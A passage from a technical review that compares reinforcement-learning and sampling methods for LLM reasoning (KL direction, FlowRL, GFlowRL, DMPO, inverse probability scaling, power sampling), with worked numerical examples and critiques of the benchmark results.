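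Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, and the model averaged 70.4 over seven benchmarks with forward KL and 68.0 with reverse KL. Nearly all of the difference comes from five extra AIME problems out of 60.

The methods compared in the table differ in more than the direction of KL, because the rehearsal method also splits the data and stores old answers. Li and colleagues ran a cleaner test within their own scheme, using divergences between reverse and forward KL. Spider pass@16 rose from 80.1 to 82.5 and then 83.6 as the divergence moved from near reverse KL toward forward KL, and it was 85.7 with forward KL itself, so the direction does seem to matter.

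The exact optima keep the same proportions among correct answers under either penalty, so the difference probably comes from the samples used to estimate each one. The reverse KL estimate uses texts from the current model, so it omits any answer that the model has stopped writing. The forward KL estimate uses texts from the base model, where that answer still appears, so training can restore it.

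Papers that report using a reverse KL penalty do not always follow its gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that GRPO's usual code, which adds an estimate of the penalty directly to the loss, does not. By the paper's formula, the average gradient weights each token by its base-model probability divided by its current probability. Averaged over the current model's choices, this is the gradient of the forward KL for the next token, measured on texts that the current model has begun. A baseline that uses this code therefore tests a mixture of forward and reverse KL. When Shah and colleagues placed the penalty in the reward in a way that gives the correct gradient, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did better both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data. Some of the harm that papers attribute to reverse KL may therefore come from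 its implementation.

### Proofs that the base model rarely or never writes

Even a model that matched the filtered target exactly would keep the base model's relative probabilities among correct proofs. If the base model writes one proof by induction for every thousand by algebra, so will the filtered model, and a sample of 256 valid proofs of the theorem will have only a 23% chance of including one by induction. This hardly matters for a theorem that algebra can prove, but it matters more if the same imbalance carries over to a new theorem that only induction can prove. A rarity bonus or an anchored reward can change these proportions.

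Training is harder on theorems that the base model almost never proves. If the base model proves a theorem once in a million attempts, the filtered target still exists and contains only correct proofs, but training can't move toward it until the model samples one. The Lean runs sampled about 102,000 proofs for roughly 9,800 theorems, or about ten per theorem. The chance that ten attempts at such a theorem include a valid proof is about 1 in 100,000. As in GRPO, a theorem contributes nothing to the update when all four proofs in its group fail, so the model can improve on it only through what it learns by proving other theorems.

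## Training that samples solutions in proportion to their reward

Maximizing reward doesn't determine how a model should divide probability among solutions that earn the same reward. Another family of methods trains the model to sample each solution in proportion to its reward, so solutions with equal rewards are equally likely. The idea comes from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which build objects such as molecules step by step and learn to produce each one in proportion to its reward.

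For language models, the target distribution is usually proportional to exp(η r(y)), where r(y) is the reward of path y. The inverse temperature η controls how strongly the target favours high rewards. Some methods also multiply by the base model's probability p(y). The resulting distribution, proportional to p(y) exp(η r(y)), maximizes KL-penalized reward with penalty coefficient β = 1/η.

The table shows both targets for the running example, with a reward of 1 for correct paths and 0 for wrong ones.

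| | Base model | No base factor, η = 2 | No base factor, η = 5 | Base factor, η = 2 | Base factor, η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct path 1 | 0.20 | 0.153 | 0.315 | 0.381 | 0.441 |
| Correct path 2 | 0.15 | 0.153 | 0.315 | 0.286 | 0.331 |
| Correct path 3 | 0.10 | 0.153 | 0.315 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Wrong path, answer B | 0.30 | 0.021 | 0.002 | 0.077 | 0.004 |
| 25 rare wrong paths together | 0.25 | 0.519 | 0.053 | 0.065 | 0.004 |
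| Correct mass | 0.45 | 0.460 | 0.945 | 0.858 | 0.992 |

Without the base factor, the target no longer reflects the model's original probabilities, which favored some correct paths over others and plausible texts over implausible ones. At η = 2, the total probability of the rare wrong paths doubles because the target no longer gives them less weight for being rare.

A higher η solves this in the example because there are only 26 wrong paths. But among all possible texts, wrong ones outnumber correct ones by too much for any practical η to offset. If one text in 10¹⁰⁰ were correct, the target at η = 15 would give correct texts a total probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁹⁴. A usable method therefore has to keep the base factor or apply the target only to texts the model has already sampled.

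### FlowRL

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, start from the target without the base factor, but the method they train with includes it. For each sampled path, they compute how far the current model π is from the target and minimize the square of the gap:

(log Z + log π(y) − η r(y) − log p(y))²

This is the trajectory-balance loss from GFlowNets. Computing the normalizer Z over all texts is infeasible, so a small three-layer network learns to predict log Z from the language model's internal representation of the problem.

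In the running example with η = 2, log Z is 1.35. Before training, the gap for path 1 is 1.35 − 2 = −0.65, so the update raises the path's probability. The gap closes when that probability reaches 0.381. If it overshoots to 0.60, the gap becomes +0.45 and the update lowers it even though the path is correct, which training on a reward for correctness alone would never do.

Zhu and colleagues prove that FlowRL's loss has the same expected gradient, up to a constant, as the reverse KL divergence to the target, provided that the samples come from the current model. Maximizing reward with a KL penalty also minimizes that divergence, as derived in the first section. FlowRL's setting of η = 15 corresponds to a penalty weight β of about 0.07. Describing FlowRL as a move from maximizing reward to matching a distribution therefore fits a comparison with GRPO at little or no penalty, but not one with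 penalized training in general.

Unlike this ideal, FlowRL standardizes rewards within each group of eight answers. This makes the gap between right and wrong answers at least 2 instead of 1, which at least doubles the effective η. FlowRL also reweights samples that come from a slightly older version of the model. Without this reweighting, average accuracy falls from 35.6% to 26.7%.

The third change is a length correction. The log-probability of a path is a sum over its tokens, and for answers of up to 8,000 tokens it made the gradients explode. FlowRL therefore divides both log-probabilities by the number of tokens, but not the reward. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *GFlowRL* that if all answers have L tokens, the inverse temperature is effectively L × η. For 1,000-token answers it is 15,000, equivalent to a β of about 0.00007. A target this sharp is almost the same as the filtered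 target of the previous case.

When lengths differ, their formula also favours longer correct solutions. Suppose η is large and a base model gives a probability of 0.05 to each of two correct solutions, one twice as long as the other. At the corrected optimum, the short solution has a probability of 0.2 and the long one 0.8. The effect grows as the base model's total probability of correct solutions shrinks. Liu and colleagues call the distortion mild because lengths vary only modestly within a group, but on hard problems even modest differences could matter.

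### FlowRL's results against GRPO

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and averaged accuracy over 16 attempts per problem on six benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 35.6% with FlowRL, 32.5% with GRPO and 32.0% with PPO. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.4% with FlowRL, 38.3% with GRPO and 43.3% with PPO. At the larger size, FlowRL led GRPO by 19 points on both MATH-500 and Minerva. On AMC 2023, however, it trailed GRPO by three points at the larger size and ten at the smaller.

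The GRPO baseline looks weak. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score only from 54.5% to 57.1%, whereas Yue and colleagues reached about 76% with reinforcement learning on the same base model. The papers use different prompts and sampling settings, but part of FlowRL's lead may be due to poor tuning of the baseline.

If FlowRL preserved more alternative solutions than GRPO, its lead should grow with the number of attempts. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, it led GRPO by 4.7 points in average accuracy and by 4.0 points in pass@16. This result doesn't suggest that FlowRL preserves more alternatives, though sixteen attempts are too few to be sure.

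### Removing the learned normalizer

Liu and colleagues found that FlowRL became unstable as models grew. In one published run, the gradient's size reached at least one million in 55 of 421 training steps, whereas with GRPO it never rose above about six. They attribute this to the normalizer network, which starts from random values and has only a few hundred steps to learn.

A test of this replaced the normalizer network's output with random numbers drawn independently of the problem. The 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy was 36.2%, slightly above the 35.6% with the learned network. This is plausible because the normalizer adds the same amount to the gap for every answer to a problem, so its contribution cancels out of the average update and affects only the noise in individual updates. For the 32-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 44.7% with random numbers and 48.4%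 with the learned network, so the learned values may have reduced the noise at that size.

GFlowRL estimates log Z for each problem by averaging η r(y) + log p(y) − log π(y) over the answers already sampled for it. Once the model matches the target, this expression equals log Z for every answer. GFlowRL also clips the gap so that one extreme answer cannot dominate an update.

| | Base model | GRPO | FlowRL | GFlowRL |
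|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0 | 32.5 | 35.6 | 40.9 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-32B | 22.7 | 38.3 | 48.4 | 50.4 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.5 | 75.8 | did not converge | 78.3 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-235B-A22B | 81.3 | 82.4 | did not converge | 83.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, 7B, average accuracy | 30.7 | 32.8 | 37.4 | 38.6 |
| LiveCodeBench, 7B, pass@16 | 49.5 | 52.3 | 56.3 | 58.1 |

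The clearest improvement is that training now works on the two Qwen3 models, which activate only part of their network for each token. On the larger one, GFlowRL trained for 30 steps beat GRPO trained for 100 steps by about one point.

The comparison on the Qwen2.5 models is less reliable. The benchmark scores for GRPO and FlowRL match, to the second decimal, those Zhu and colleagues published from runs with eight answers per problem, whereas GFlowRL's listed settings use 16 answers per problem and different sampling during evaluation. The clipping also accounts for much of the gain. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.0%, only 1.4 points above FlowRL.

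In shorter runs, accuracy hardly depended on η, staying between 36.4% and 38.2% as η went from 1 to 15. The length correction could explain this, since even η = 1 acts like η = 1,000 when answers are 1,000 tokens long. If so, the method's preference for higher-reward answers is much less moderate and graded than the phrase "in proportion to reward" suggests.

GFlowRL solved many more programming problems than DeepCoder, a model trained from the same starting point with a variant of GRPO. Given 16 attempts at each of 408 Codeforces problems, GFlowRL solved 108 that DeepCoder did not, while DeepCoder solved two that GFlowRL did not. But in one of the examples that Liu and colleagues give, the solution is a one-line formula and DeepCoder produced no executable code, so unfinished outputs may explain part of the difference.

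### Matching within a group

*Beyond Mode Collapse* avoids computing a normalizer over all texts by defining the target distribution only over the answers in one sampled group. Its method, DMPO (distribution-matching policy optimization), gives each answer a target share proportional to exp(η r), where r is the answer's reward, with no factor for the base model's probability. It computes the model's shares in the same way from the average log-probability per token, then adds the squared difference between the two sets of shares to GRPO's loss. The paper presents this as an approximation to forward KL and uses squared error because its gradients stay bounded.

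The best settings put η near 1, which is low. In a group with two correct and two wrong answers, each correct answer has a target share of 0.366 and each wrong one has 0.134, so the wrong answers' shares total 27%. If only one answer in a group of eight is correct, the wrong answers' shares total 72%. GRPO's part of the loss has to provide the rest of the training signal that favors correct answers.

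The method matches these shares using the average log-probability per token, not the probability of the whole path. This average must be 1 higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one, for example with typical token probabilities of 0.90 and 0.33. Over 1,000 tokens, that makes the correct path e¹⁰⁰⁰ times more likely. The paper's proposition that a perfect match makes path probabilities proportional to exp(η r) therefore does not follow when the method averages over tokens.

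The main experiments use optimization problems with many valid solutions of different quality, such as finding a short tour through a set of cities. The quality ratio compares a solution with a conventional solver's result and is zero if the solution is invalid. DMPO had a quality ratio of 43.9% on text problems, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, and 43.1% on image problems, compared with 38.4%. On six mathematics benchmarks, DMPO averaged 44.5%, GRPO 42.5% and FlowRL 40.2%, so FlowRL's advantage over GRPO did not hold on these benchmarks.

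Distribution matching produces these gains only when combined with reward maximization. A model trained on the matching loss alone scored 38.5% on the image problems, almost the same as GRPO. Longer answers may also have contributed to the improvement, since DMPO's stayed near 400 tokens while GRPO's shrank to fewer than 200.

The method also depends on which solutions happen to be in the group. In *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) apply a similar method to image and robot models and note that a mode must appear in the group before it can gain probability.

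### Dividing the reward by the outcome's probability

Inverse probability scaling, the proposal of *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, reaches a reward-proportional target by changing the reward. The paper first analyses a model with one adjustable score per outcome, where an outcome might be a final answer. Under expected reward, the log of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at the rate

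pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

where the advantage a is the outcome's reward minus the current average. When two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more likely one pulls ahead.

Suppose the only two possible outcomes each have a reward of 1 and start with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The average reward is also 1, so both advantages are zero and neither probability changes. The paper's claim that collapse is inevitable even with equal rewards is too strong for this case. The probabilities drift only if there is also a worse outcome to compare against, or if there is sampling noise in an algorithm that does not subtract the group average.

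If a wrong outcome has a probability of 0.10 and the correct ones stay in the ratio 60:40, their probabilities are 0.54 and 0.36. Both correct outcomes have an advantage of 0.1, so the log-ratio grows at a rate of 0.1 × (0.54 − 0.36) = 0.018. This drift is slow, but nothing in the objective reverses it. Integrating the equation gives a ratio of about 70:30 when the wrong outcome has fallen to 1%, and 83:17 when it has fallen to 0.1%.

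Inverse probability scaling divides each reward by the outcome's current probability, which the update treats as a constant. The log-ratio then changes at the rate

(rᵢ − rⱼ) − (pᵢ − pⱼ) × (sum of all rewards).

For the two outcomes with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, this rate is −0.2 × 2 = −0.4. Their probabilities are 0.54 and 0.46 after one unit of training time, and 0.51 and 0.49 after two. With the wrong outcome present, the rate is −0.36, twenty times as fast as the earlier drift and in the opposite direction. Training converges to probabilities proportional to the reward itself, so a wrong outcome with zero reward ends with zero probability. A KL penalty would restore some of the base model's preferences.

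The method estimates each outcome's probability from its frequency in the group. If six of ten answers are A, four are B and all are correct, the scaled rewards are 1.67 for A and 2.5 for B. Subtracting the average of 2 leaves −0.33 and +0.5, so the update moves probability from A to B. Ordinary GRPO would make no update, because all ten rewards are equal. A lower limit on the estimated frequency keeps very rare outcomes from receiving extremely large rewards.

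The language-model experiments use HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have several valid answers. A model might have to propose causal graphs that fit some observations, block structures that match a view from above, or logical formulas that agree with given data. The table shows the percentage of valid answers that a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model found under equal sampling budgets.

| | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
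|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0 | 12.8 | 43.9 |
| Block structures | 31.6 | 26.9 | 90.0 |
| Logical formulas | 9.5 | 10.7 | 60.7 |

These gains are far larger than those of the other methods and measure coverage directly, but they come from small puzzles for which a program can list every valid answer. On a mathematics problem with one correct answer, all correct samples have the same frequency and therefore the same scaled reward. After GRPO standardizes the rewards, the advantages are exactly what they would be without the scaling, so the method does nothing to preserve a second way of reaching that answer.

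### New methods and new wordings

With a right-or-wrong reward, a target defined over paths does not distinguish a new method from a new phrasing. In the running example, the first two correct paths use the same equation with different wording, and the third uses symmetry. The equation method gets two thirds of the probability on correct paths without the base factor, because it has two phrasings, and 78% with it, the same share as in the base model. An even split between the methods would require a label for each path's method, which the reward does not provide. The bonuses for rare correct paths described earlier have the same weakness, since an odd phrasing can be as improbable as an original idea.

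*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* reports a small grid experiment that distinguishes variety in outcomes from variety in the paths to them. Two end points earn the same reward, but 35 routes lead to the first and seven to the second. Choosing evenly among the routes would send 83% of attempts to the first end point. A model trained with GRPO went there on nearly every attempt, while one trained with inverse probability scaling reached the two end points about equally often but still used only a few of the routes to each. In a reasoning problem, the routes to one end point would correspond to different arguments for the same answer.

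HypoSpace's checker treats formulas such as "x AND y" and "y AND x" as the same answer, so a model cannot raise its score by reordering terms. The checker does not examine the reasoning behind an answer.

To evaluate FlowRL, Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to rate the diversity of 16 attempts at each AIME problem from 1 to 5. The rating was meant to measure differences in approach, so the judge was instructed to treat differences in notation and wording as trivial. A set scores 1 if at least 14 attempts use essentially the same approach, and 5 if no approach accounts for more than three. FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO, the best of the other algorithms.

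The judge rated all 16 attempts, though, including wrong ones. FlowRL's accuracy on AIME was between 11% and 24%, depending on the model and year, so at least three quarters of the attempts were wrong. A model that fails in many different ways can earn a high diversity score even if its correct attempts all use the same method. Rating only correct attempts, and the same number from each model, would remove this problem.

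Liu and colleagues used the same scale with a different judge and reported scores of 1.21 for GRPO, 2.64 for FlowRL and 3.93 for GFlowRL. They compared the gaps between these scores with the variance of repeated ratings, 0.53, but the relevant figure is the standard deviation, about 0.73. GFlowRL leads GRPO by nearly four standard deviations and FlowRL by less than two.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* infers diversity mainly from solution quality, on the grounds that a model will settle for a valid but mediocre solution if it stops exploring. But a model could also improve by getting better at a single strategy, so better solutions don't show whether it uses several methods or words one method in different ways. DMPO's entropy was lower than GRPO's, which the paper interprets as confident, structured reasoning. That may be right, but it isn't evidence that the model kept more solutions.

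## Sampling from a sharpened base model without training

The methods in the last four cases all train a model against a reward. Karan and Du instead leave the base model unchanged and, without using a reward, sample answers from its power distribution with exponent α. They report that this comes close to GRPO on mathematics and beats it on programming. The approach assumes that among the paths a model could write for a given problem, the likelier ones are more often correct.

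### Low temperature and the power distribution

Setting the temperature to 1/α sharpens the next-token distribution with little extra computation. It raises every next-token probability to the power α and renormalizes at each step. Karan and Du prove that this differs from sampling from the power distribution, though many people treat the two as the same.

A two-token example shows how low temperature differs from the power distribution. The numbers are adapted from Karan and Du's, which add up to only 0.9. Suppose a model writes "ab" with probability 0.44, "ba" with 0.28 and "bb" with 0.28, and never writes "aa". The first token is "b" 56% of the time. With α = 2, low temperature squares the first-token probabilities, giving weights of 0.44² = 0.194 for "a" and 0.56² = 0.314 for "b", so the share of "b" rises to 62%. The power distribution squares the probabilities of whole paths first,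 then adds up those that start with the same token. This gives "a" a weight of 0.194 and "b" a weight of 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.157, so the share of "a" rises from 44% to 55%.

Tomihari and Sato give the general rule. Compared with low temperature, the power distribution multiplies the odds of token a against token b by

exp((α − 1)(H_b − H_a)),

where H is the Rényi entropy of order α, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the continuations of that token. For N equally likely continuations, H is ln N, which gives the factor of 2 in the example. At α = 4, a token with 100 equally likely continuations loses by a factor of a million to a token with only one.

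Karan and Du consider this useful for reasoning, because a bad early step can trap a model among many continuations that are each unlikely. But a good step can also have many continuations that are each unlikely. In the running example, where three paths share the correct answer, the power target with α = 4 gives that answer a probability of only 0.21. If the first token determined which answer a path reaches, low-temperature sampling with the same exponent would give the correct answer a probability of 0.84.

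### The sampler

Drawing from the power distribution directly would require a sum over every possible text. Karan and Du avoid the sum with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which only needs the ratio of two paths' probabilities. Their sampler builds an answer in four steps:

1. Extend the text by a block of 192 tokens, using low temperature.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far and rewrite everything after it, again at low temperature.
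3. Compute [p(new)/p(old)]^α × q(old)/q(new), where q is the probability that the rewriting step produces that version. Keep the new version if this ratio is at least 1, and otherwise keep it with a probability equal to the ratio.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 ten times, then go back to step 1 until the answer is complete.

The q terms correct for the rewriting step producing some texts more often than others. If that step used the base model at ordinary temperature, the ratio would simplify to [p(new)/p(old)]^(α − 1). At α = 4, the sampler would then always accept a version twice as likely as the old one, and would accept a version half as likely one time in eight. Accepting some less likely versions allows the sampler to leave a mediocre solution. With enough repetitions, the output follows the power distribution, but *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth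 and Moss, 2026) finds that realistic compute budgets are too small for this.

### Accuracy and cost

Karan and Du used α = 4 and compared their sampler with GRPO models trained only on mathematics, so HumanEval (164 Python tasks) and GPQA (198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science) lie outside that training. Felix Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu later reran the sampler on the same models in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026). The table gives single-attempt accuracy in per cent from the original experiments. The last two columns give the gain from power sampling over low-temperature sampling, in percentage points, first in the original and then in the rerun.

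| | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO | Added, original | Added, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 | +5.8 | +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 | +6.1 | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 | +3.6 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 | +7.8 | +5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 | +9.8 | +2.5 |
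| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 | +1.5 | −0.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 | +3.0 | +3.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 | +14.7 | +2.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 | +7.1 | −0.7 |

With the two Qwen models, power sampling scores three to four points below GRPO on MATH500 and four to six points above it on HumanEval. Its 60-point lead on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini is weak evidence for power sampling, because GRPO had made that model worse than its base.

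Low temperature alone accounts for 62% to 77% of the improvement over the base model on MATH500 and HumanEval. In the rerun, whole-path sharpening contributes less in most cases than it did in the original results, and on GPQA it contributes nothing. Low temperature alone took Qwen2.5-7B to 64.3% on HumanEval in the rerun, above Karan and Du's original figure for power sampling. The rerun changed the exponent on HumanEval and the block size on GPQA, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable.

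Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu's sampler rewrites its output from positions where the entropy of the next token jumps, rather than from random positions, which usually fall in the middle of a routine calculation. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH500 from 67.4% to 71.9%.

Karan and Du also report that power sampling keeps its advantage when the model gets many attempts at each problem. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, it solved more problems than GRPO at every number of attempts above one, and it matched the base model at the largest number. But for an answer of T tokens, power sampling generates about 10T/(4 × 192) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. For the average MATH500 answer of 679 tokens, the factor is 8.84, so 16 attempts generate as many tokens as about 140 ordinary ones.

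The factor grows with length and reaches about 40 for an answer of 3,072 tokens, the longest the experiments allowed. Karan and Du note that answering a set of problems this way takes roughly as much generation as one pass of GRPO training over a set of the same size. But training happens once, while the sampler repeats the extra generation for every answer.

### Looking ahead instead of rewriting

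Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, reduce this cost by choosing well the first time. They show that the power distribution gives each possible next token a weight of

p(token)^α × ζ(token), where ζ(token) = Σ p(continuation | token)^α.

The first factor is the low-temperature weight, and the second, ζ, adjusts it for the possible continuations. In the two-token example, ζ is 1 after "a", which has only one continuation, and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 after "b", which has two equally likely ones. The weight of "b" is then 0.56² × 0.5 = 0.157, as before.

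ζ is also the average of p(continuation)^(α − 1) over continuations drawn from the base model, so a handful of trial continuations can estimate it. The method compares eight candidates with eight trial continuations each, and it works in blocks to avoid doing this at every token. Because it divides one noisy estimate by another, the result is biased in the statistical sense. Ji and colleagues reduce this bias with the jackknife, which combines the full estimate with versions that each leave out one continuation. Without the correction, accuracy was 4.3% lower on average.

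For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, the time per problem fell from 2.5 minutes to 0.22, and accuracy was 75.8%, slightly above the original sampler's 74.8%. A majority vote over 16 ordinary samples reached 78.9%. Over eight attempts at each of 100 problems, the rate of duplicate answers was 58% with low temperature, 63% with this method and 83% with GRPO. More accurate models naturally produce more duplicate answers, but GRPO's accuracy lead of about three points is too small to explain its much higher duplicate rate.

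### Planning, guessing and a confident mistake

Ji and colleagues illustrate the benefit of looking ahead with a toy model that has to add 2 and 2. It starts by planning with probability 0.4 and by guessing with probability 0.6. Planning gives the right answer 95% of the time and guessing 55% of the time. Guessing is the more likely first step, but the most likely full path is planning and then answering correctly, with probability 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. Low temperature sharpens only the first step's probabilities, which reduces the probability of planning to 16%. The power distribution, which accounts for whole paths, raises it to 55%.

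The four path probabilities in the original example can produce the opposite result if the paths have different meanings. Suppose the model guesses with probability 0.4, and 95% of its guesses are the same wrong answer, 5. With probability 0.6 it plans, and then it always reaches 4 by one of two calculations.

| | Base | Low temperature, α = 4 | Power, α = 4 | Original example | Reversed example |
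|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path 1 | 0.38 | 0.165 | 0.548 | Plan, right | Guess, wrong |
| Path 2 | 0.02 | 0.000 | 0.000 | Plan, wrong | Guess, right |
| Path 3 | 0.33 | 0.577 | 0.312 | Guess, right | Plan, right |
| Path 4 | 0.27 | 0.258 | 0.140 | Guess, wrong | Plan, right |
| Accuracy, original | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.86 | | |
| Accuracy, reversed | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.45 | | |

In the reversed example, the power target raises the probability of the confident shortcut from 0.38 to 0.55, and accuracy drops from 0.62 to 0.45. Low temperature does much better because it adds the probabilities of the two correct calculations before sharpening. A sampler that reproduced the power distribution more accurately would make the error more frequent. Ji and colleagues warn in their impact statement that the method could sharpen a base model's biases or hazardous knowledge as effectively as its mathematical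 ability.

### Choosing the exponent for each problem

Karan and Du found α = 4 best on average, with accuracy fairly stable above α = 2, whereas Ji and colleagues saw it decline at α = 8. Such averages can hide large differences between problems. In *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried exponents of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 on 20 MATH500 problems. One problem did best at 16, while another already reached 100% accuracy at 2. Accuracy averaged 17 percentage points lower with α = 4 throughout than with the best exponent for each problem, and 13 points lower with α = 2. Some of this gap is due to chance, because choosing the best of five noisy measurements tends to favor lucky results. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) uses the term "dose mismatch" to describe how the same exponent affects different problems by different amounts.

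Xiao and colleagues derive a formula for when a larger exponent helps. If c is the correct mass at the current exponent, it changes at the rate

dc/dα = c(1 − c) × gap,

where the gap is the average log-probability of correct paths minus that of wrong paths, both measured under the base model and averaged over the current power distribution. In the running example, the gap is +0.89 at α = 1 and reaches zero near α = 1.4, which is why the correct mass peaks there. As α grows, only the likeliest path on each side matters, and the gap approaches ln(0.20/0.30) = −0.41. Further sharpening then keeps reducing accuracy.

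Computing this gap requires an answer key, so the adaptive method uses agreement between answers as a stand-in for correctness. It draws four answers at α = 4, then raises α if the answers that agree with the others also have higher probabilities, and lowers α if they don't. For example, if three answers agree and have log-probabilities of −40, −42 and −44, while the fourth disagrees and has −34, the method lowers α from 4 to about 3.5. It continues until it has drawn 12 answers, then returns the majority answer among those sampled at the final α.

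| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, fixed α = 4 | 70.6 | 74.8 | 42.4 |
| MATH500, adaptive | 73.4 | 81.4 | 47.2 |
| HumanEval, fixed α = 4 | 62.2 | 57.3 | 47.0 |
| HumanEval, adaptive | 73.2 | 62.8 | 51.8 |
| GPQA, fixed α = 4 | 31.8 | 38.9 | 34.5 |
| GPQA, adaptive | 36.9 | 42.9 | 38.9 |

Xiao and colleagues label all of these figures pass@1, but the adaptive rows report results from voting, while the fixed rows report single samples. A fair test would compare the adaptive results with votes over 12 samples at α = 4, which the main results don't include. Ji and colleagues' results from voting over 16 ordinary samples give a rough idea of how much voting contributes. For the same three models, those votes scored 67.0%, 78.9% and 46.2% on MATH500, between one and six points below the adaptive method.

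The exponent also can't change much under these settings. With four answers per batch, a single update can change α by at most 0.58, and the budget allows only two updates before the last batch. Apart from a fallback to α = 1 when the sampler works badly, α therefore stays between about 2.8 and 5.2, so it can't reach 16 or 2, the values that suited the problems used to motivate the method. The theory is sound, but voting may explain much of the gain in the table.

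### When likelier paths are right

Likelier answers can be right more often across a set of problems even when power sampling would not improve accuracy. For example, this happens if every answer to an easy problem has a log-probability of −20 and 90% are right, while every answer to a hard problem has a log-probability of −80 and 10% are right. Across both problems, likelier answers are right far more often, but within each problem all answers are equally likely, so raising their probabilities to a power changes nothing. Power sampling only changes the relative probabilities of answers to the same problem, so it can improve accuracy only if the likelier answers to a given problem are more often right.

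Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, measured both relationships with models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3 families. Across the problems in a benchmark, likelier answers were correct more often in most cases. The link was strongest on MATH500. It was negative for base models on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, so a base model's likely responses on IFEval often break the instructions.

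To measure the relationship within problems, they drew 32 low-temperature answers to each question. The correlations were spread evenly around zero, and the average was positive only on MATH500. This matches the rerun of Karan and Du's sampler, in which whole-path sharpening beat low-temperature sampling on MATH500 but not on GPQA. Low-temperature answers already come from the more likely part of the distribution, and this narrow range tends to weaken any correlation. The result therefore casts more doubt on the benefit of going beyond low-temperature sampling than on sharpening in general.

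Zenn and Geiping compared eight decoding methods, two of which target the power distribution. None reliably beat low-temperature sampling across benchmarks, even when the best settings were chosen after seeing the results. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) reports that sharpening at inference time scored below ordinary sampling for models with 4 billion parameters.

The correlation within a problem also tended to be stronger when more of the 32 answers were correct. Probability is thus most informative on problems that a model already answers well, where accuracy has little room to improve. On hard problems, where a better way to choose between paths would help most, it is much less informative, and a larger exponent may just make the model repeat its most probable wrong answer more often.

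## Training a model on its own likelihood, compared with training on correctness

Decoding methods only approximate the power distribution. If that distribution is a good target, a method that comes closer to it should give better answers. Training can test this because its updates accumulate, whereas a sampler starts again with every problem. In several experiments from 2026, training a model toward text it already assigned high probability helped at first and then ruined the model.

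### Four objectives in one training setup

Reinforcement learning only needs a number for each sampled path, and that number can be the path's log-probability under the base model instead of a score for whether its answer is correct. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie compared training on likelihood with training on correctness, using the same algorithm and data. The table lists their four objectives, where p is the base model, q is the model being trained, and r is the reward for a correct final answer.

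| Objective | What training maximizes | Optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | r | always correct, otherwise undetermined |
| Correctness with a sharpened reference | r − β KL(q‖pᵅ) | proportional to pᵅ exp(r/β) |
| Likelihood | log p | the single likeliest path |
| Power target | −KL(q‖pᵅ) | proportional to pᵅ |

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct were trained for 500 steps on the MATH competition problems. A stronger model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, was trained for 1,000 steps on a different collection of problems and tested on harder ones from the AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 competitions.

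Training Qwen2.5-3B on its own likelihood raised its MATH500 score from 58.3% to 63.5% at the best checkpoint, but the score fell to 19.6% by the end of training. Training the same model on correctness raised the score to 66.9%, with no later decline. Llama's score rose from 38.2% to 40.9% and then fell to 1.9% with likelihood training, but reached 51.5% with correctness training.

As the 4-billion-parameter model trained, the likelihood of its outputs rose throughout, while its accuracy on held-out problems rose briefly and then fell sharply. The drop in accuracy was not caused by a failure of optimization, since the training objective was to increase likelihood and it did.

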